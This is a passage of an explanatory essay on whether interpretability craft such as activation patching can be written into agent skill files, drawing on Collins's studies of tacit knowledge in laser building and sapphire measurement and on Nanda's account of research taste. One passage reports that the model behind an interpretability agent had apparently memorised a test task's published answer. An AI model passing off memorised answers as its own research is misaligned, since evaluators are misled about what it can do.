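# Can interpretability research craft be written down for AI agents to follow?

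## What would it mean to write interpretability research down for an agent?

Interpretability researchers examine and change a neural network's internal workings to learn how it produces its outputs. They use published methods, but also judgement that they seldom publish, such as which odd result to pursue, when to distrust a finding, and when to stop. Researchers call part of this judgement research taste. AI systems now run some interpretability studies, and the people who assign the work often give them a file of written instructions. Whether such a file can convey a researcher's skill is partly a question about AI and partly an older one in the sociology of science, which has long studied how experimental skill passes from one laboratory to another.

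### What the researchers study

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write a passage, a program picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its predictions improve, but nobody writes the rules that produce the scores. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do.

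The network processes the text in a series of layers. GPT-2 Small, an old and small OpenAI model that researchers still use to try out their methods, has 12 of them. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. An activation is the set of numbers that the network computes at one point inside it while processing a particular input. Anyone who has the model's files can record every activation in a run. They can also overwrite an activation partway through and let the run continue.

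Sharkey and colleagues set a practical standard for understanding a network's decision-making. Researchers meet it when they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Such understanding matters for AI safety because tests show a model's behaviour only in the situations that somebody thought to test. Researchers would like to monitor a model for internal signs of dangerous behaviour, alter the mechanism responsible, and predict what the model will do in new situations. In their early 2025 review, Sharkey and 28 co-authors from AI companies, universities and research groups judged that the field was still a long way from most of these goals.

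### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is a standard way to find out which parts of a model matter for a given behaviour. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs followed by a measurement. The numbers below are for GPT-2 Small and come from the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens.

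1. In the clean run, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The sensible next word is "Mary". The model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 3.337, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable. The researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, one word differs: the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that Mary gives the bag away. The sensible answer is now "John", and Mary's score minus John's drops to −3.202.
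3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen point (the output of a single attention head, say) the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. Everything else still comes from the corrupted sentence.
4. The researcher measures how far the answer has moved back towards "Mary", with the formula: effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted).

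If the patched run gave a difference of exactly zero, meaning the model had no preference between the names, the effect would be (0 + 3.202) ÷ (3.337 + 3.202), or about 0.49. (The zero is invented; the other two figures are real.) A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer, so this one head would account for about half of the difference between the two sentences. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every head and plots the results. The heads that stand out are candidates for the circuit, the group of components that together produce the behaviour.

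The basic procedure for activation patching is easy to write down. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets it out in six steps that a beginner could follow. The rest of the guide covers the many choices within those steps.

The choice of the second sentence is one example. To learn how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher can patch in activations from "The Louvre is in" to find the parts that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead finds the parts that store the language of the prompt, and may not affect the parts that recall the fact. Patching only traces the difference between two prompts, so it misses components that treat both alike.

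The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts are necessary for it. If an answer depends on two heads together, restoring either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who copies only in that direction will miss both. Some models also contain backup heads, which take over part of another head's job when a researcher disables it, making the disabled head look less important than it is.

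Zhang and Nanda measured how much one such choice can matter: whether to corrupt the prompt with random noise or by swapping in a different word. On factual questions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, but the peak didn't stand out when they swapped words. On the task with the two names, the two methods flagged different heads in GPT-2 Small, and both missed important heads that earlier researchers had found. Zhang and Nanda took this as a sign that finding the whole circuit requires extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching. They also recommended swapping words over adding noise, because noise may push the model into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Two careful people can therefore follow the same written procedure and report different results, and a later paper can turn some of the choices behind the difference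 into advice.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect whether they contain some concept, such as whether a sentence is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues list it as an open problem that probes detect correlations, whereas patching tests causes by intervening on the model.

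Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network neuron by neuron. Attention heads have the same problem. Researchers therefore train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning.

### Agents, scaffolds and skill files

An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by running code and using tools. The model only produces text, so a separate program runs the commands in that text and feeds the results back. The scaffold consists of this program and the instructions given to the model, which together set what the model can do and in what order.

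Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent of this kind for circuit research, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A person gives the agent a task and a list of the components in a known circuit, and it tries to explain what each component does. In each round, it reviews the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests new experiments. These can include activation patching, for which it writes its own pairs of prompts. An outside program runs the experiments. The loop ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis without requesting more experiments. It took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. The prompt, the tools, the order of the rounds and the stopping rule are all parts of the scaffold that the researchers had to write.

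An agent loses what it works out in a session when the session ends, unless somebody saves it. *SoK* (2026), a review of skills for agents, treats this loss as the reason for having skills. A skill file, usually named SKILL.md, contains written instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them. It sits in a folder that may also hold scripts and reference documents.

An agent loads a skill in stages. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the file must open with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which explains what the skill does and when to use it. The agent sees the names and descriptions of all its skills from the start, which takes about 100 tokens per skill. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the body of the file, which the specification recommends limiting to 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files in the folder only if it needs them.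 The body has no required format, but the specification suggests including step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases.

A skill for activation patching might have the description "Finds which components of a language model cause a behaviour. Use when the user asks where or how a model computes something." A request to find the heads that make GPT-2 Small choose "Mary" would match it. The agent would then read the body, which might contain the steps above, a rule for choosing the second sentence and the location of a script that runs the sweep.

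*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers equip agents, argues against loading everything at once because a longer context does not reliably improve performance and detailed instructions can become noise. In tests reported in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026), staged loading used fewer tokens, made agents more reliable and improved their choice of skill, but also made them slower.

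This arrangement has a drawback for research in particular, because an agent opens a file when a task resembles its description, and much research judgement applies at moments that nobody has described as a task. A warning about backup heads is useful only if the agent has read it before it dismisses a head as unimportant. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which uses the same format, also limits the opening list of skills to about 2% of the text that the model can take in at once, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. When a user has installed many skills, Codex shortens the descriptions and may leave some skills off the list.

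Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. People had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Anthropic then gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

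Promoters of agent skills describe them in terms of human know-how. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. Jones, in *Agent Skills*, a post for the foundation, argues that an agent may be able to perform a task without knowing a team's process or what the team considers a good result, and that a skill gives people a place to write these down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) goes further and likens skills to an agent's "muscle memory". That comparison is awkward because a skill file contains only what somebody managed to explain, and muscle memory is the usual example of something people can do but cannot explain.

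### Tacit knowledge, and three questions about it

Sociologists of science call the part that goes unexplained tacit knowledge, an idea that comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. The working definition in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) is knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or has not been" set out in formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions.

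The two halves of that quotation cover very different cases. Some knowledge stays out of print because a journal has no room for it, or because a scientist would rather keep a trick of the trade private. At the other extreme, people form acceptable sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it, and Collins thinks aspects of experimental practice are similar. He counts both as tacit because a visit to the laboratory can pass on either. The line between them shifts as a science matures, because its practitioners notice things they used to do without realising it and can then write them down.

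For anyone who wants to instruct an agent, the definition runs together two questions that need separate answers, and a third comes after them.

Researchers may not be able to put the craft of interpretability into words. Suppose a researcher looks at a plot of patching results and says that it is too clean to be true. Perhaps she is applying a rule that she could state if pressed, which could go straight into a skill file. But if she is relying only on having seen a great many plots, the best she could offer is a collection of examples, and it is an open question how much of her judgement they would convey.

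The existing guides and skill files show how much interpretability craft people have already written down. The advice from Zhang and Nanda and from Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, covers some of the craft of activation patching. If the files leave something out, that is only weak evidence that it can't be written down. Until recently there may have been little need to write it down, because newcomers with a supervisor nearby could ask.

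Only experiments can show whether an agent that follows written instructions does good research, and their results are easy to misread. An agent may fail despite excellent instructions because it never opened the file or lacks an ability needed to follow them. It may also succeed with poor instructions because its model learned from the field's papers and code in training. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model behind their agent had memorised the published answer to at least one of their six test tasks. A good result from an agent with a skill file is therefore weak evidence that the file conveys the craft. Giving the same agent the same problem with and without the file is a more informative test, but it works only if somebody can tell which attempt produced better research.

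## What happened when scientists tried to copy experiments from written instructions?

In the early 1970s, physicists in several British laboratories tried to build a new kind of laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. They had suitable training and equipment, and the device was cheap. In *The TEA Set*, Harry Collins (1974) traced how each laboratory learned to make one. Sociologists still return to the study when they ask what written instructions can convey.

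### A laser that nobody built from the papers

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, but above a very low pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a spark between two wires. The Canadians avoided this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser instead of along it. Until then, nobody had run a gas laser at more than about half atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

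Collins started in the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser. At each laboratory he asked for the names of others, which led him to two government laboratories and five university departments. This method could miss a laboratory working in isolation, the kind that might have succeeded from the papers alone. So he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and looked up papers that cited the original articles. The questionnaire found three of the seven laboratories, the grant applications four and the citations one, but none of these searches found a new laboratory. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

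A working laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). He could therefore tell which laboratories had acquired the skill without relying on anyone's opinion of their work.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or through people who moved between the two. Collins called this "a very clean result" in an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018). Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped involved somebody working elsewhere for a longer period.

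Builders often failed even after visiting an expert, and had to visit or telephone again. Who the expert was also mattered. Physicists told Collins about two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. A British group that entered the field too late for his sample built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy didn't work. They couldn't explain why, and they gave up.

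Seven laboratories is a small sample, and Collins acknowledges that he chose a field that suited his argument. The field was so new that few of the physicists had learned its tricks as students, and the skill showed up in objects he could see. He also accepts that somebody could reinvent the laser without help. His result comes from people relying on a particular set of documents, so it depends a lot on how good those documents were.

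### What the documents lacked

Some scientists deliberately wrote incomplete documents because they wanted credit for being first. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities also saw one another as competitors. Physicists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask could leave without the important details.

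Collins later told Physics Today that the journals contained very good information about how to build the laser. That is hard to reconcile with his 1974 description of early articles that some physicists thought would mislead a builder. The difference matters because we can learn little about the limits of good instructions from failures with bad ones. Experts also gave some of their help by telephone, so they could presumably put part of the missing knowledge into words when asked.

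Better evidence comes from details that the experts had not noticed. The laser needed a very fast pulse of current, and a long wire slows such a pulse because it has more inductance (a tendency to resist changes in current). A circuit diagram shows the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode as a line, without giving its length. Collins explained to Physics Today that somebody working from the diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Somebody who had visited a successful laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. At first, some builders copied the short lead without knowing why it mattered.

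The electrodes caused a different problem. One British laboratory received equations for their curved shape, got the impression that it had to machine them very accurately, and found this impossible. Another British laboratory succeeded by filing the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbour.

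The equations were correct and complete, but in this case their precision did harm. The missing information was that a rough curve would do. That takes one sentence to write, but the laboratory that supplied the equations doesn't seem to have known it. Even the experts didn't understand the device well. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

### The sapphire that rang for longer in Moscow

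Collins found a second case among physicists designing gravitational wave detectors. They wanted mirrors made from a material that vibrates for a long time once it starts ringing. The quality factor, or Q, measures this. Q = π × f × τ, where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size.

For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had never measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. The crystals vibrated around 40,000 times a second, so the Russian value corresponds to a decay time (τ) of about 53 minutes, and the best value elsewhere to less than seven minutes. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results, and others wondered whether the Russians had special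 crystals.

To make the measurement, a physicist hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps its ends above the cylinder and pumps the air out of the chamber. The physicist sets the crystal ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and uses a laser to follow the vibration as it dies away. Friction in the thread, movement at the clamp and leftover air all drain energy and lower the reading, but very little can raise it by accident. A high value, like a smoking wall, is therefore good evidence of success, while a low value could mean either a poor crystal or poor technique.

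In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't obtain a high value on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group worked on it for three weeks with 20 different suspensions, but got no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had said.

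The group kept trusting him because they had watched him work. They also had a practical reason to continue. Peterson and Panofsky (2021), in *Self-correction in science*, distinguish replication that tests a claim from replication that lets researchers use it in their own work. The Glasgow physicists wanted better mirrors, so they had more to lose by giving up than someone who only wanted to check the Russians' claim.

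Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. In mid-June, after another week of work, the group measured a Q above 10⁸, the first such measurement in the West. They got a similar result with an American-grown crystal, which counts against the idea that the Russian crystals were special. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

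The case for personal contact is weaker here than in the laser study, because a bad crystal partly caused the long failure over the winter, and an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Russian result independently. However, the record of what the visits taught is unusually detailed.

### Grease and patience

Some of the lessons could each be written in a sentence. The Glasgow group had been pumping out air for two and a half hours before every measurement. Checkhov took half as long and accepted a worse vacuum, because he needed the best vacuum only for the final run. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used threads about as long as those planned for the full-size detectors. A diagram in the Russians' book showed a short thread, but a reader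 could easily have thought the drawing was simplified.

Grease was harder to explain. The Russians had written in the same book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they didn't specify how much to use. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip.

Checkhov demonstrated two methods. In one, he rubbed lard into a thick silk thread, wiped most of it off, and hung the crystal from the thread, which left a thin track of grease on the crystal. He then rehung the crystal with a finer thread resting in the track. In the other, he drew the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had the right skin for it, so they began to record in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. One of them told Collins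 that he could roughly judge the amount of grease by looking at the band on the crystal.

The group's leader thought they had mainly learned patience. Before the visits, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they were tempted to accept it as the crystal's true value. Checkhov would continue for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. The same flaw in the suspension could produce the same low number every time, so agreement between runs was weaker evidence than it usually is.

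### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins used the sapphire study to divide tacit knowledge into five kinds, based on what stops one scientist from passing it to another. The examples below come from both studies, except the one about native speakers, which Collins usually uses to illustrate the last kind.

| Kind | What stops it from passing | Example | How it can become routine |
|---|---|---|---|
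| Concealed | Scientists keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no room for it | Laser builders answered questions but volunteered nothing | Visitors see the trick, and word spreads |
| Mismatched salience | The expert and the learner pay attention to different variables | The Glasgow group had no reason to ask about the length of the thread | They watch each other work, and the difference becomes obvious |
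| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey it, but a demonstration can | The right amount of grease | An expert shows people |
| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising it | Laser builders copied short leads without knowing why | Researchers discover why it matters and write it down; until then, it spreads by imitation |
| Uncognisable | People can do it without knowing how they do it | Speaking a native language | Newcomers absorb it through apprenticeship until the whole community has it |

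People can also get around the problem by building the skill into a device that works as soon as the user turns it on, which Collins calls a "turnkey" method. Only the builder then needs the skill.

In practice the categories overlap. Collins places the choice of thread under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. He found no sign that uncognisable knowledge, the most mysterious kind of tacit knowledge, passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared what he calls the language of science. It therefore seems to have played no part in the 20-year failure, and much of the knowledge that did play a part was easy to state once somebody had noticed it.

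*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, questions whether the short lead is an example of knowledge at all, even unrecognised knowledge. Nobody knew anything about the lead's length, and the lasers worked because people had copied a design. This seems right, and it matters in practice because a person who copies a working object also copies features whose importance nobody has noticed, whereas a person who writes a description will probably leave them out. The scripts that accompany a skill file can also pass on some of these features, as long as the agent runs them instead of writing its own versions.

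### Why a longer list may not be enough

Collins generalized from the laser study by contrasting two models of research. *Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the "algorithmic model", a competent stranger can repeat an experiment by following a finite list of instructions, like a recipe. In the "enculturational model", learning to do an experiment is more like joining a culture. Its members know which differences between two experiments matter, often without being able to explain how they know.

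Part of the argument for the second model is that any two experiments differ in countless ways, such as the day, the bench and the lengths of wire. No list can cover every difference, so a writer will usually include the ones that already seem important.

The other part is that every rule needs somebody who knows how to apply it, and a further rule about how to apply it raises the same difficulty. Collins refers to Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, which shows the problem. The tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a rule that if those premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise adds the rule to his list of premises but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another rule to connect the longer list to the conclusion, and so on without end. However many rules the tortoise accepts,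 he still has to make the inference himself.

Collins's example is the symbol x in algebra. A pupil has to know that x usually means the same thing in chalk, in print and in speech, whatever the day of the week, although a capital X may mean something different. The x in "x = 5y" has the same value as the x in "5y = x", but not the same value as the x in "x = 5z", unless y and z are equal. In another sense, x is used in the same way in all three equations. Collins points out that as the list of rules grows, it starts to resemble a list of every past use of x, which gives no guidance for the next use. A teacher can explain in a week how to move terms from one side of an equation to the other, but it would be odd to say that the teacher taught the class to use symbols that week.

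The regress argument shows that written rules can't be the whole of a skill. It doesn't identify any particular piece of research craft that nobody could write down, because a reader who already has most of the skill may need only a few more sentences. The Glasgow physicists, for example, did not need a rule for reading a graph. How much instructions help depends on what the reader can already do, so we can't tell from the regress argument alone how much they would help a language model.

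### Perhaps it only costs too much to write

The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) object, in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, that much of what people call tacit is knowledge nobody has found worth writing down. Writing takes time and may give away an advantage, and it brings little benefit when the only likely readers work nearby. If writing takes less time, gives away less or reaches more readers, people will write down more.

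They also argue that a group can seem to work by instinct when its members have learned a shared manual so well that they no longer consult it. An outsider who never sees the manual may conclude that none exists.

Both of Collins's studies contain evidence that supports the economists. The advice about the vacuum and the thread was easy to write down, and so was the fact that banister rail would do. By the time his laser paper appeared, a journal had published a far more detailed article, with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. Two Canadian firms had bought rights to the laser, and at least one was selling it with some success as a finished instrument. One British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one. Collins also thought that the sapphire measurement was on its way to becoming a turnkey procedure.

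The way people used these better documents supports the economists less. An American university laboratory set out to build the laser from the detailed article and began by telephoning the article's authors to check that the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. The Canadian inventors gave the firms continuing advice as well as engineers' drawings.

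*Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* describes Paul Duguid's philosophical objection that a reader needs a codebook to understand a coded message. The codebook is itself a message, so the reader needs another codebook to understand it, and so on without end, as in Achilles' problem.

The economists' account explains concealed knowledge and mismatched salience well. It also explains part of the grease problem, since a determined laboratory could presumably have weighed the grease and published the amount. But it explains unrecognised knowledge poorly. No payment would have led the first laser builders to report the length of the lead, because they didn't know it mattered. People tend to discover such details when a copy fails and someone who has seen a working version examines it.

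### Following the protocol in psychology

Since the laser and sapphire cases, scientists have tried hard to write better instructions. After a series of failed replications in the early 2010s, many psychologists began to publish their full materials, data and computer code. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues studied 16 Dutch-funded replication projects that took place after this change. They interviewed the 16 project leaders and about 20 other researchers, watched researchers work on six of the experiments, and collected about 200 documents.

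The replicators expected the job to be simple. One said there was no room for creativity because she had to do everything by the book, but once she started work, she found that she understood the original instructions differently every time she read them. Another, who was replicating a brain-scanning study, praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to the original authors. Even new protocols written for other laboratories to follow had the same problem. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several joint replications had to go through one such protocol with its authors in a video call.

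In one experiment, an assistant had to be strict and cold to put participants under stress. She learned to do this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked her trainees to go through the experiment as participants. Another researcher told an assistant that she would have to get a feeling for the eye-tracking machine, and gave her phone numbers to call if it didn't work.

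The replicators responded to these difficulties by writing down even more. They published logbooks, photographs and the rules behind their decisions, although some doubted that anyone would read it all. They still saw full instructions as the ideal, even after their own experience had shown the limits of such instructions. Many of the questions they asked the original authors were about missing details, which a better paper could have included. The assistant's cold manner was a different kind of difficulty because it took practice.

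Larger projects have tried to measure how much skill matters. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which began in 2011, attempted to repeat studies from prominent journals. According to *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, its organisers rated in advance how much expertise each replication would require. The original results were similar whether the rating was high or low. Among the replications rated as needing moderate or greater expertise, most effects were close to zero and a few were medium or large. The easier replications did not show this split.

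That pattern would appear if some replicators lacked the necessary skill. It would also appear if difficult experiments were more often wrong, and psychology has no clear physical sign to tell the two explanations apart. The project probably understates the problem as well, because many of the hardest experiments were never tested. Trial and Error reports that the organisers selected 158 studies but found willing replicators for only 111, and that the rest typically needed special participants or equipment.

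### Reporting how hard it was

Someone who is failing to copy a result needs to know whether failure is normal at that stage. Collins compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who believed it took one minute to learn would fall off for a few minutes and conclude that bicycles can't be ridden. A physicist told him that an older kind of laser took so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did.

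Scientific papers usually don't report how difficult a procedure is, and Collins proposed that they should. He calls this a second-order measure of skill, because it describes the difficulty of the procedure instead of how to carry it out. His example, with invented figures, reports that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs of around a day each, and that a new sample now takes about seven two-hour runs, with a range of one to 13. He would add a chart showing how many runs each of the last ten samples needed.

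This would take only a few lines and would cover both the first success and the routine difficulty that remains afterwards. Collins compares the sapphire measurement to golf, which stays hard even for people who can play. He expects some resistance, because scientists normally write as if their work had gone smoothly, and a long record of failure could look like weakness.

The same few lines could go into an agent's skill file. An agent might get the same number from several runs and report it as the answer, as the Glasgow group did before Checkhov's visits. A record of how many attempts others needed would give it a reason to continue, but the agent wouldn't learn from the record what to change between attempts. Checkhov knew which tiny adjustments to try because he had made the measurement before. Counting the failed runs before the first success also requires somebody to recognise that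 success, which was easy with the laser because it could scorch the wall.

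## What do interpretability researchers know that their papers leave out?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, wrote a long account of the craft for newcomers in 2025. He calls it opinionated, and another researcher might divide the work differently, but it covers much of what papers leave out.

### Four stages of a project

Nanda divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, she has no firm hypothesis yet and runs quick experiments to find out which questions are worth asking. In understanding, she has a hypothesis and tries to convince herself that it is true or false. In distillation, she reduces what she has learned to a few claims, with enough evidence to convince others.

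Exploration often takes more than half of a project's time. A paper usually makes one to three claims and supports them with experiments from the later stages, so readers see little of the exploration and nothing of the problems the researcher considered and rejected. Few people would want to read about every dead end, but somebody who learned research only from papers would know what a finished argument looks like and have little idea how anyone arrives at one.

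Good practice also changes between the stages. During exploration, a researcher can reasonably spend an afternoon on one strange prompt, and a false belief does little harm if the next experiment can expose it. During understanding, she should pick her examples at random, because she can easily choose flattering ones without meaning to. "Be rigorous" is therefore better advice for understanding than for exploration, and researchers move back and forth between the two.

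### Research taste

Nanda defines "taste" as the intuitions and judgement that guide any open-ended decision in a project, where the researcher has no obvious way to find the right answer. This is much broader than the talent for choosing problems that people often mean by the word. It also covers deciding whether an anomaly deserves attention and whether an experiment will settle a question.

Nanda thinks research taste is mostly learned, and he breaks it into four parts: gut feeling, a conceptual framework (knowledge of how the models work and what each technique can show), a sense of which problems matter to the field, and enough conviction to continue after setbacks. Papers and tutorials already contain much of the conceptual framework. Nanda's example is the activation patching guide he wrote with Stefan Heimersheim.

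Gut feeling is harder to convey. Nanda describes excitement when he sees unexpected structure, and an uncomfortable sense of instability when he wants to believe a hypothesis he hasn't tested properly. When he feels that discomfort, he asks what is causing it and designs an experiment to test that. A newcomer can do the same only if she feels uneasy at the right moments, and Nanda warns that most people become confident in their ideas well before those ideas are good.

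### Skills sorted by how fast feedback arrives

Nanda also sorts research skills by how long a researcher waits to find out whether she did well.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; reading the result of a single experiment |
| Days | Exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to change direction; rejecting a bad idea without trying it |
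| Months | Having good research ideas |

Some quick skills include a part that is slow to learn. For example, a researcher can read a plot in minutes but needs much longer to learn to notice when it doesn't support the claim underneath it.

Slow feedback limits how much a researcher can practise. Nanda recommends making a new plot every few minutes during exploration, which gives a beginner dozens of small lessons a day. If she reviews her project every two weeks, she decides about 25 times a year whether to continue. If an idea takes three months to succeed or fail, she gets four results a year, and each is hard to interpret because a good idea can fail through bad luck or a bug. Published papers offer more examples, but they mostly report successes, and Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough.

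Slow feedback also makes a skill hard to write down, because rules for it are hard to check. Suppose a rule for choosing projects doubles the chance of success from one in four to one in two. A researcher who follows it for four projects, over a year of work, still has a 5 in 16 chance, or 31%, of seeing no more than one success. That is about what she would expect without the rule, so she couldn't tell whether it was any good. She might be able to test a rule for debugging code four times in a morning.

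Nanda has written rules even for some of the skills that are slow to learn. He suggests that researchers try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours of exploring, and seriously consider another project if they have learned nothing in two days. These rules are useful, but researchers still have to judge whether they have learned anything, and a beginner chasing a meaningless anomaly may feel that she is learning a lot.

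### What a mentor supplies

Testing an idea properly can take a month, but an experienced mentor can react to ten ideas in an hour. Nanda suggests that a newcomer score her own ideas out of ten, ask the mentor to do the same, and discuss the ones where their scores differ most. Before a meeting she can write down what she expects the mentor to say, then look into any surprises.

According to Nanda, mentors also suggest first projects, direct people to earlier work, challenge results that look too good and press people to abandon projects that aren't making progress. They point out skills that newcomers lack and hadn't recognised as skills. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

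Mentors give much of this help in words, so it isn't tacit in the way that a feel for grease on a thread is. A mentor who can't state a general rule for good ideas can usually say what is wrong with a particular one. But this method teaches the newcomer to predict the mentor, who may be wrong. Nanda himself warns that many mentors are not great researchers.

### One piece of craft in full

Activation patching offers a small example of this knowledge. Suppose two components, A and B, feed an output. A component is 1 if it carries its activation from the clean run and 0 if it carries its activation from the corrupted run. The output is 1 if the model gives the clean answer and 0 otherwise. In an AND circuit, the output is 1 only if both components are 1, while in an OR circuit, one is enough.

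| Run | A | B | Output of AND circuit | Output of OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A patch reveals a component's role only if it changes the patched run's output. Restoring A in the corrupted run, where the output is 0, raises the output to 1 in the OR circuit but leaves it at 0 in the AND circuit, so A looks irrelevant there. Breaking A in the clean run, where the output is 1, lowers the output to 0 in the AND circuit but leaves it at 1 in the OR circuit, because B still works. The same holds for B, so a researcher who runs only one of the two tests can miss both components.

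Both kinds of circuit occur in language models. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like part of an AND circuit, and a head with a backup behaves like part of an OR circuit. The researcher usually doesn't know in advance which kind she has, so it is sensible to run both tests.

Even that rule can fail. Suppose A and B work together and a third component, D, can replace the pair, so the output is (A AND B) OR D. Restoring A alone gives (1 AND 0) OR 0, which is still 0, and breaking A alone gives (0 AND 1) OR 1, which is still 1, so both tests miss A. To find it, the researcher has to restore A and B together, or break A and D together. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A computer can test every pair, but there are nearly half a million groups of three, and larger models have far more heads, so at some point somebody has to guess which groups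 are worth testing.

A successful test can also mislead researchers about which components matter. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and produces the answer. Restoring only the neuron's saved activation brings the answer back completely, even though the head is also essential, because that activation already includes the head's contribution.

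### How the advice reached print

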